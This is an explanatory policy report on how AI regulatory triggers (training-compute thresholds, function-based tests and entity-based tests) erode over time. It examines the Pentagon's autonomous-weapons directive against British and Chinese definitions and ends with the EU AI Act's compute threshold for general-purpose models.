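# Regulatory triggers for AI: why sophistication thresholds erode and whether function-based ones last

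## What a regulatory trigger is and how it can stop working

A regulatory trigger is the test that determines whether the duties in a law or policy apply. For example, people who earn more than a certain amount must file a tax return, and buildings above a certain height must have sprinklers. Rules on artificial intelligence (AI) need such tests because no government wants to apply the same duties to a spam filter as to a system that could help someone design a virus. Some AI laws and company policies base the test on how advanced a system is, some on the tasks people give it, and some on the size of the company behind it.

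Even well-drafted duties do little good without a usable trigger. Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without a way to tell which products are in it. When the test is vague, cautious companies follow rules that don't apply to them, others break the law unintentionally, and more disputes about what the rule covers go to court.

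Lawmakers mostly care about risk, which is hard to measure before anything has gone wrong. So they choose a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for it. A speed limit is a proxy. The danger of a particular car depends on the driver, the brakes and the weather, but a police officer with a radar gun can measure only its speed. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, accept proxies in general, which they say the law uses "all the time", but criticise the choice of proxy in most AI thresholds proposed so far. That choice involves a trade-off, because the measures closest to risk are often the hardest to take, as Heim and Koessler (2024) observe in *Training Compute Thresholds*. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) gives two examples. Regulators can reliably measure the computing power behind a model, though it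 may be a poor guide to risk, while statistics on how people use a released model could be a good guide but are difficult to collect.

### Three kinds of trigger

A sophistication-based trigger depends on how advanced a system is, which lawmakers may judge by the computing power used to build it, tests of its abilities or some notion of intelligence. Like a speed limit, which is the same for a doctor on call and a joyrider, it applies regardless of who is using the machine or why.

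A function-based trigger depends on what a system is given to do or decide, however simple or advanced it is. Similarly, a person needs a licence to operate on patients, whether with a scalpel or a robot arm. The Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is function-based because it depends on whether the weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Such triggers are based on the idea of delegated authority, which is the power to decide or act that a person or organisation has given to a system. In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from an industry standards group, Bucci and Lu distinguish what a system is able to do from what it has the right to do. They also distinguish systems that advise from systems that execute, but acknowledge that many fall between the two, such as software that filters or ranks cases and so shapes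 an outcome without formally deciding it.

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) lists automated decision-making among the "capabilities" that a law might name. This report classes it as a function because it depends on the authority a system is given, not on its ability. Even a few lines of code can reject a loan application if a bank connects them to its lending system.

An entity-based trigger depends on features of the company, such as revenue or research spending. Banking law, for example, puts heavier duties on large banks than on small ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan want AI law to take the same approach, and offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on certain AI research. But the wording describes that research partly by its aim of matching or surpassing typical human reasoning, so the entity-based trigger still includes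 a sophistication test.

### Training compute

The most common measure of sophistication in AI law is training compute. An AI model learns by processing large amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are calculations on numbers with a decimal point. FLOP is a total, while FLOP per second is a speed. Even specialists sometimes confuse the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan, for example, at one point describe a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP as operations per second.

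Heim and Koessler use one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, as a reference point. Running at its rated speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, or roughly 10²² in a year. The table extends their figures and adds examples from Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of models.

| Training compute | A100 chips running for a year | Cost of the computing in 2024 | Example |
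|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | about 10 | about $70,000 | Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, used less than this |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | about 1,000 | about $7 million | GPT-4, at an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | about 10,000 | about $70 million | Grok-3, at an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ |

These costs exclude staff and earlier experiments, and are based on a rental price that Heim and Koessler call optimistic. In the same year, Bullock and colleagues estimated that a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost more than $100 million. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, and several US measures set one at 10²⁶.

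### Catching too much and too little

A trigger is over-inclusive if it catches cases that do not need regulating, given the purpose of the law, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that do. Schuett takes examples from attempts to define AI. A definition that covers any system able to achieve goals would include programs that play board games, which do not need regulating. It would also miss a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails at its goal, even though that failure is what makes it dangerous.

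Any trigger will have some of both faults on the day it takes effect. Erosion is the later widening of the gap between what the trigger catches and what it was meant to catch. It has several causes, which call for different remedies.

### How triggers fail

A fixed threshold can become outdated as technology advances. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted about 30 publicly available models above 10²⁵ FLOP in April 2025 and forecast 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 103 to 306. A threshold meant for a few exceptional models would then cover many. They also tested a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. In their median forecast, it captured a steady 14 to 16 models a year. Epoch AI likewise defines frontier models, the most advanced of their time, by rank, as the top five by training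 compute at release. Monetary thresholds can also become outdated, so entity-based triggers share the problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect it to be milder for these triggers because companies change more slowly than models, which is plausible, though they offer no figures to support it.

Changing the number does not help once the proxy stops tracking the risk. Heim and Koessler relate training compute to risk in three steps. More compute goes with lower loss (the model's error on its training task), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect, but they expected any weakening to be gradual. In September 2024, months after their paper first appeared, OpenAI released o1 and the much smaller o1-mini, models that "think" before answering and perform better the longer they run. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would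 almost certainly have fallen below the 10²⁶ threshold in a California bill of that year, although it could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Part of the capability now came from computing done after training, which a training threshold does not count. *Beyond Training* (2026) therefore keeps such thresholds only as a first screen for models that may be highly capable. This failure mainly threatens sophistication-based triggers, especially those that use a proxy for another proxy.

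A trigger can also stop working because nobody can measure the property it rests on any longer. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, count fairly authoritative measuring methods among the strengths of compute, along with the chance that operators of computing facilities could check the figures. But compute is getting harder to define. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether a developer should count the computing that produced artificial training data, a failed run restarted from an earlier point, or the running of a model that goes on learning after release. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it examined relied on developers' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Outsiders can only estimate compute, and in mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that it put above 10²⁵ FLOP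 and another 22 that it thought were below the line but could not rule out. Where it had to infer compute from test scores, its method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

A trigger based on tested capability does not rely on compute as a proxy, but capability is harder to measure. Bullock and colleagues note that developers generally cannot measure a model's capabilities until they have trained it, which is late for any rule about training. Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if finding a dangerous property brings legal duties, a developer has a reason not to look for one. Intelligence is an even worse trigger, because experts do not agree on what the word means.

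Function-based triggers contain no number that technical progress can make obsolete, and Schuett finds that information about what a system is for is easy to obtain. One weakness is that the regulated party can leave the category on paper while the risk remains. Suppose a law covers decisions made without human involvement. An employer can avoid it by having a clerk approve each rejection the software proposes, one every few seconds, although nothing has changed for the applicants. This is nominal human involvement, in which a person formally makes the decision but in practice adopts the system's output. Entity-based triggers have a similar weakness, because a developer could spread its research budget over several companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and banking regulators already have doctrines for treating commonly controlled companies as one, and that with so few firms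 at the frontier, any such manoeuvre would be obvious. There is no comparably easy way to detect nominal human involvement.

Compute thresholds are harder to game than their critics tend to admit. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer using a given method cannot cut training compute without weakening the model, but could lower the model's score on a particular test while keeping its abilities. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists some ways around a compute threshold, including distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one.

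A function-based trigger can also fail when the function moves to a place the definition does not name. A law that covers the final decision to hire misses software that discards most applications before a manager sees any. Lawmakers can broaden the definition, but it may then cover too much. A Texas bill of 2025, HB 1709, counted as a decision anything with a material effect on access to a job or service. On Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, an employer who merely advertised a vacancy on social media might have had to write an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. They oppose this kind of law and picked an unflattering example, but the difficulty is real, because wording broad enough to cover earlier steps in a decision can also cover routine office work. Schuett, who favours naming applications, concedes that new ones will almost certainly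 emerge and rates the flexibility of such definitions only "debatable", while rating capability-based definitions as flexible.

Older law is only limited evidence that function-based AI rules will last. Bennett Moses, in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, remarks that killing is murder whether it is done with bare hands or a newly designed device, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that general common-law rules outlive "bespoke but brittle" ones made for a particular technology. But the law of murder names a harm and applies once that harm has happened. Most AI rules are meant to work earlier, so they have to name a step on the way to harm, and they can stop working if the steps are rearranged. In a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), Bennett Moses concludes that technology-neutral drafting alone cannot keep a statute working as technology changes, and that agencies,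 courts and law reform bodies have to help.

### Upkeep and failure

A trigger that needs regular adjustment has not necessarily failed. It has failed once no new setting of the same test would cover the right cases. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by how many million theoretical operations it could perform per second. Commercial machines soon reached the threshold, and the Clinton administration raised it repeatedly to avoid harming American manufacturers. Eventually the metric itself became obsolete, and for several years, according to Bullock and colleagues, the controls were ineffective at best.

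*A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026), a review of 62 legal works, makes a related distinction between lag, which is a process, and obsolescence, which is the condition of a particular rule. A rule may be obsolete because people no longer obey or enforce it, because its means no longer serve its ends, because its purpose has expired, or because it now does harm. An eroded trigger usually fits the second description. Companies still comply, but the duties fall on the wrong companies or don't cover the dangerous system.

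Someone must also have the power to update a trigger. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, contrasts the EU's AI Act, which lets the European Commission amend the compute threshold itself, with California's SB 53, which requires only an annual reassessment. A US agency may need several months to several years to rewrite a definition through the ordinary procedure. It also isn't obvious whether a compute threshold should go up or down. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since models can then reach the same capability with less compute, while evidence that the covered models are fairly harmless is a reason to raise it. A list of regulated uses also needs updating whenever a new use appears.

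### Four questions for any trigger

Four questions help to find out what has happened to a particular trigger:

1. What did the trigger catch when its authors wrote it?
2. What does it catch now?
3. Can a regulator establish at reasonable cost that a system or company meets it?
4. Can someone escape it without reducing the risk?

Comparing what a trigger caught then with what it catches now shows how far it has eroded, in either direction. The question of cost is close to what Schuett calls practicability, and *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) makes it concrete by recommending that each element of a definition correspond to something an authority can observe or a company can document. The question about escape depends on its final words, because some escapes are what lawmakers hoped for. A driver who avoids a fine by slowing down makes the road safer. A developer that stays under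 a compute line by training a weaker model also lowers the risk, but one that gets the same abilities out of less compute only avoids the duties.

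## Autonomous weapons in US, British and Chinese policy

An autonomous weapon is, roughly, one that finds and attacks a target nobody has chosen for it. The United States defines such weapons by what the operator leaves to the machine, while Britain and China have used definitions that depend on how advanced the machine is. The three governments were classifying much the same guns, missiles and drones, so their policies allow a fairly direct comparison of function-based and sophistication-based triggers.

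The US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive's definitions are based mainly on the operator's role in selecting and attacking targets, rather than on "the technological sophistication of the weapon system".

### Definitions that almost no weapon meets

In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, the British Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous if it was "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and could choose how to act on them. An automated system, by contrast, follows fixed rules, so its output is predictable. The ministry expected autonomous systems to be in effect "self-aware" and to understand their situation as well as a human does.

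By that standard, the Royal Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that protects ships, was merely automated. In its automatic mode it detects an incoming missile, assesses the threat and fires without a sailor choosing the target, but it does not understand anyone's intent. A drone that hunted people using a camera and a few rules about shapes would also have counted as automated. The ministry repeated the definition in 2017 and said that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Under that definition, Britain could have kept its word while buying weapons that chose every target themselves.

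In *AI in the UK* (2018), a House of Lords committee objected that Britain's definition of an autonomous weapon was "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments. It thought the difference kept Britain from taking a full part in international debates, and asked for a new definition within eight months. The government refused, but its 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, moved towards a function-based approach by requiring "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. When another Lords committee asked for a formal definition at the end of 2023, the government declined again, partly because it feared that any official definition would become the starting point for a ban.

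The definition China submitted to UN talks in April 2018 was narrower still. It listed five traits of a lethal autonomous weapon: it is lethal, it works without human intervention or control throughout its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills regardless of conditions and targets, and it learns from its surroundings until its abilities exceed human expectations. Only the absence of human control concerns delegated authority. Learning is a test of sophistication, and no competent army would want a weapon that nobody can stop, since it could not call off an attack on its own troops.

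If a weapon must have all five traits, any weapon with an off switch falls outside the category. In the same month, China announced that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, which under its own definition would have required it to give up almost nothing. In 2022, China kept the five traits as the criteria for "unacceptable" weapons and added a category of acceptable weapons that remain under human control.

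Both categories could stay empty while real weapons selected targets, because selecting a target takes very little intelligence. A munition that homes in on radar signals can do it with a receiver and a rule for what counts as a match. A definition based on understanding or learning excludes such a weapon no matter how much authority its users give it. Both definitions missed these weapons from the day officials wrote them, so the gap is not a result of erosion.

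Progress in AI could also bring the wrong systems into the British category. A language model that turns a commander's written order into a plan arguably meets the 2011 test today, even if it controls no weapon, while the radar-homing munition still fails it. There is also no agreed way to check whether a machine understands intent, so a ministry could avoid the "autonomous" label by calling its weapon automated.

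### How the Pentagon's directive works

The US Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human ...". The department's revision, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), dropped the word "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning is the same.

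A semi-autonomous weapon "is intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. It may still, by itself, find and track potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator selects, time the shot and steer itself in the final seconds. For example, a missile is semi-autonomous if a pilot fires it at a particular aircraft and it then follows that aircraft on its own.

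| Category in the 2023 directive | What the operator does | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the individual targets or the specific group | Not needed, unless the weapon also has an autonomous mode |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack that the weapon has begun | Not needed for certain defensive uses against equipment, such as shooting down incoming missiles |
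| Autonomous without supervision | Activates the weapon | Needed, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some jamming |

Every weapon in the table must go through testing and legal review. Senior review is an additional step, in which three of the Pentagon's most senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before the armed forces receive it. They check, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask the operator for further input. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in urgent cases.

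The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch a weapon that then picks its own targets, without steering it or approving each shot. The directive does not ban any weapon, although the Congressional Research Service notes that news reports often suggest it does.

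Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, called the changes "relatively minor clarifications and refinements" (Breaking Defense, 2023) and said that a bureaucratic deadline had prompted them. Human Rights Watch (2023), which considers the policy inadequate, agreed that the revision did not radically change it. However, the revision extended the defensive exemption to networked defences, where the weapon sits somewhere other than the base or ship it protects, and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. It also dropped the 2012 rule that a waiver could not remove the legal review, although another paragraph still requires the armed services to review the legality of their weapons.

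The rule on lost communications also changed. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform had to be unable to choose new targets when it lost contact with its operator. The 2023 text omits this rule from its exemption for semi-autonomous weapons, but exempts only those with no mode intended for autonomous operation. A drone that switches to finding its own targets when jamming cuts the link would therefore still need senior review.

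The central test thus remained in place through a decade in which computer vision improved enormously. That is evidence for function-based triggers, but the test faced little pressure because the Pentagon wrote it for itself, can waive the review it leads to, and faces no company arguing in court that the test doesn't apply to it.

### Four weapons against the definition

Israel's Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, flies over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. The operator decides where to send it but not which radar it hits. Under the 2023 text, a kind of target, such as radars in general, does not count as a specific target group, so the Harpy does not qualify as semi-autonomous. Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, also concludes that the Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's technical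 definition of an autonomous weapon. The directive's test therefore covers a weapon that was about twenty years old when officials wrote the test. The British doctrine of 2011 would have called the Harpy automated, and it fails at least the learning requirement on China's list.

The Kargu-2, a Turkish strike drone, is harder to classify because the facts are disputed. A 2021 UN report described its use in Libya against supply convoys and retreating fighters, without a data connection between operator and drone. Some analysts concluded that it had acted fully autonomously, but its manufacturer, STM, says that a human operator performs the precision strikes. The missing data connection does not prove that the drone chose its own targets, since an operator might have selected the convoy before losing contact. The definition gives a clear answer once investigators know whether a person or the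 drone selected the target, but they may never be able to tell from the wreckage.

Anduril, an American defence company, makes the Altius 600 and 700 drones, which can recognise and track targets and hunt in coordinated groups. It has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a person who supervises and can intervene. But its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each attack, which would make the Altius semi-autonomous. The same aircraft could therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on its software settings and the orders of the unit flying it. The directive partly addresses this by requiring senior review of weapons that have both modes and forbidding commanders to modify an exempt weapon for autonomous use without approval.

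In Just Security's most difficult hypothetical example, reconnaissance spots a formation of enemy tanks, and 20 minutes later a brigade sends a swarm of drones to attack it. The swarm is semi-autonomous when it takes off, because the directive gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. By the time it arrives, the tanks have scattered to take cover. If the swarm then searches the area for individual tanks, it could be considered to be still attacking the group that the commander selected, in which case the weapon needed no senior review, or to be selecting targets itself. The drones and their software are the same under either reading, and the classification is in doubt only because the tanks moved.

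### Weak points in the wording

The 2012 text did not define "specific target group". The 2023 text defines it as a discrete group and excludes general classes and types, such as a particular model of tank. But it does not limit the group's size, its geographic spread or the age of the sighting. The requirement to keep attacks within an intended time and area only partly solves this problem, because an area can contain tanks from several formations, as well as other vehicles that look like tanks from above.

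A more basic problem is that "can select" describes a capability. Read literally, it makes the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon partly sophistication-based, and as recognition software becomes cheaper, more drones will meet it even if operators always choose the targets. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends instead on what the weapon "is intended" to do, so a drone that can pick targets but is meant to attack only the operator's choices seems to satisfy both definitions. Just Security resolves this by testing whether a weapon is "able and authorized" to select targets. That reading is sensible and restores the emphasis on delegated authority, but the word "authorized" isn't in the directive's definition.

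When a trigger depends on intention, a programme's managers can declare one intention and build for another. They can also avoid senior review by adding a human approval step. This step makes the weapon safer, as the trigger is meant to, if the operator has the time and information to refuse. But it hardly changes the risk if the operator approves dozens of targets at a glance, much as with nominal human involvement in civilian decisions.

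The directive's exemptions do not depend on how much authority a system has. It leaves out cyberspace capabilities, so it would cover a drone that chose and bombed a power station but not software that chose the same station and disabled its controls. It also leaves out unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone that picks out targets and passes them to artillery is exempt unless someone treats it as part of the gun's weapon system. Because the directive binds only the Department of Defense, it does not cover armed drones that the CIA operates.

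Pentagon officials have a reasonable chance of establishing which category a weapon belongs to. Programmes must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption, both before development and before fielding. A working group, which Scharre (2023) counts among the revision's most significant additions, advises on whether a weapon needs senior approval. Outsiders have much less information. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

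Even the public information on whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons has become vaguer. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) reported that the country was "not known" to have them in its inventory. The 2026 edition reports only that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing them. Both editions use the term for weapons that operate without human supervision, whereas the directive's broader category also includes supervised guns such as Phalanx, which US ships carry too. Congress now requires an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029, as well as notice of any waiver.

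### Software that chooses targets for other weapons

The directive applies to weapon systems, which people usually picture as drones or missiles, but much of the work of choosing targets now happens in software that collects reports from many sensors and directs many weapons. This is the central point of *Defining Autonomy*, a June 2026 brief by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

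The paper's main evidence comes from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. A single attack by a small piloted drone can require three to six people, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor feeds, an engineer and a commander who decides whether to strike. Armies therefore have a strong reason to let software do more of the work. Ukraine's Delta system started in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and now combines drone video, satellite images, acoustic sensors and civilian reports. The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made an official long-term programme in March 2026.

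Bondar and Mande point out that the directive's definition is already functional. They argue that software that assigns targets and decides when to strike them can "select and engage" in the directive's own sense, and will soon do so without an operator. They would therefore define an autonomous weapon as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is the software commanding one. Otherwise, the Pentagon's testing and accountability rules would apply to the drone but not to the software that chose its targets. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) goes further than the brief on timing, saying in its summary that such software is "already" selecting and engaging.

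The definition just given is narrow and keeps the directive's test but extends what the test applies to. But Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". This broader version could include software that schedules aircraft repairs or forecasts the weather for a raid, which would repeat the mistake of civilian bills that count every influence on an outcome as a decision.

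The brief also slips back towards sophistication when it describes autonomy on board a drone. It defines genuine autonomy as giving a machine a goal and letting it work out how to achieve it, which is close to the British doctrine of 2011. This may explain why the brief states that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy of this kind, but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Just Security can classify Russia's V2U drone more easily because it applies the Pentagon's functional test, and the drone can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

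Just Security favours a modest update that would keep the directive's categories, set clearer limits on specific target groups and explain where new uses of AI belong, including "agentic" systems that propose plans to commanders. It concedes, however, that weapons may become parts of a larger network and that most of the autonomy may no longer lie in the weapon itself. It therefore disagrees with CSIS less than the titles suggest.

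The verbs in the definition, "select" and "engage", have lasted well, and the difficulty is mostly with the term "weapon system". That term may need clarifying more than replacing, since the Pentagon's dictionary, to which the directive refers, defines it broadly as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, services and personnel. Guidance could state that targeting software counts as related equipment when it sends orders directly to weapons. Neither that guidance nor CSIS's narrow definition would cover software that only recommends targets, because a person still selects them.

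The revised directive makes this boundary finer than it first appears. The 2012 version defined target selection as determining that the military would attack a particular target, but the 2023 version defines it as the "identification" of a target for engagement. The directive also lets semi-autonomous weapons identify "potential targets" for the operator. Whether a program has identified a target or only a potential one depends on how seriously a person considers its suggestion.

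### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

These distinctions became a public issue in February 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, answered that the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons but wanted to use AI for "all lawful purposes" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Since US policy permits autonomous weapons, a contract for all lawful purposes would still have allowed the department to use Anthropic's models in them.

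On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Anthropic defined its restriction by function but justified it by the current state of the technology. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said current AI systems were not reliable enough to power autonomous weapons without endangering troops and civilians. If reliability is the only objection, the case for the restriction weakens as the models improve. An objection to handing over the decision to kill would still apply however reliable the models became.

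The term "fully autonomous weapon" also did not fit what the military was reportedly doing with Claude. According to a June 2026 NOTUS news report, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the model helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. If officers selected every target, no weapon involved was autonomous under Directive 3000.09, however much Claude influenced what the officers saw. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That may be true in practice, but the directive does not require it. A human "in the loop" usually means one who selects the targets, and the directive sets out a procedure for approving weapons that work without one.

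### The rewrite that Trump ordered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews after that "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems". The 2012 text already required the Pentagon to reissue, cancel or reconfirm the directive within five years, and would have expired after ten, although CSIS describes the new schedule as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum added the yearly pace and the explicit link to AI capabilities.

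The president ordered a new text because the technology had changed, but that does not necessarily mean the function-based trigger had become outdated. Much of the directive consists of duties, such as how to test a weapon and what an operator must be able to see on a screen, and those can become outdated while the trigger stays sound. The memorandum does not identify any weapon that the definition wrongly includes or omits.

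The order has other aims, including faster adoption of AI and contracts that prevent suppliers from disabling systems the military depends on. In an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen and Horowitz discuss a provision on ending contracts with companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology, which many people see as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. The order is therefore weak evidence that the trigger has eroded, and the gap around targeting software is better evidence.

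Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be outdated within six months, but Horowitz, who had by then left the Pentagon, said that his team had written the 2023 version to adapt to new technologies. Rounds is probably right that testing methods can become outdated that quickly, but the central definition can probably adapt as Horowitz's team intended.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. By early December there was still no public sign of an updated directive, so the 2023 text remains the latest available, and outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has changed the definition. Members of Congress may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why it was made.

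In the meantime, officials will likely have to classify more weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department plans to bring its scattered drone programmes under a single headquarters, which should begin operating by 1 October 2027.

### The Senate's provisions

Congress may write part of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defence bill that would make the existing review process a legal requirement. The bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it would prohibit the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. This prohibition is purely function-based because it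 applies to any such system, however reliable.

The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, promoted similar language (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*). NOTUS objects that the bill does not explain what human judgment would look like. The phrase itself does not, but the Arms Control Association lists fairly concrete requirements behind it. Operators must be able to supervise a system and intervene or end its operation, fail-safes must allow manual control, and the system must keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

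Those records would address the weakness that the Kargu-2 exposed, because investigators could check whether a person or a machine had selected a target, at least for American weapons. The bill would also create a repository of failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational test office would do much of the testing, though the department had proposed to cut the office's budget by two-thirds.

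Another bill, from Adam Schiff, would give a designated human commander final authority over any use of force involving autonomous or semi-autonomous AI weapons, according to MeriTalk's summary. The boundary between the two categories would then matter much less, so relabelling a weapon to escape the rule would achieve little. The bill would still not settle how closely the commander must examine each attack. The defence bill had not yet reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it in June.

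### The UN talks

Countries have discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts took over in 2017 and works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In 2023 the UN secretary-general called for a binding ban by 2026 on weapons that function without human control. Just Security judged in July 2026 that the talks had not met their main goals, partly because governments disagreed about how to define autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service had also found in March that international forums had no agreed definition.

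A definition matters more in a treaty than in the Pentagon's directive, because countries would have to give up the weapons that meet it. A government can support a strict ban without giving up any of its weapons if it first secures a definition that excludes them all, as China's 2018 list would have allowed. About 30 countries have called for a pre-emptive ban, but the United States does not support one.

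The expert group's drafts have nevertheless moved towards defining these weapons by function. Its working text of late 2024 described a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target, and engage it, without human intervention in those tasks. The weapon did not have to learn, understand intent or be impossible to stop. The mention of technological components also makes it easier to include targeting software than under a definition read as covering only the drone or missile. The group was still negotiating the text in 2025.

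## The EU's computing threshold for general-purpose models

General-purpose AI models can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced of these models. These companies must test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Companies can calculate this figure, whereas a ministry that defines autonomy as understanding has no way to test its weapons against that definition.

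Most of the Act covers AI systems rather than general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, the Act regulates systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Lawmakers added the chapter on models while negotiating a bill that had been organised mainly around uses.

### A relative definition and a fixed number

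The Act calls the stricter category "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

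Under that definition, whether a model qualifies depends on how it compares with others, so it could keep every ability it had on release and still stop qualifying because better models had overtaken it. The European Commission accepts this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but explain how it intends to enforce the Act. It expects the bar to move as capabilities increase and risks change.

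A company can't easily tell where an unfinished model will rank, so the Act adds the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP. For many language models, the guidelines offer a simple approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ = 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Because developers choose P and D in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate C before the main training run starts. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will.

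A developer can contest the presumption in its notification. Under Article 52, it must show that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It might, for example, use benchmark results to argue that the model is much weaker than its training compute suggests. The Commission will not accept the argument that safety measures have made a model harmless. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case, and it can later reverse a decision that favoured the developer if the facts change.

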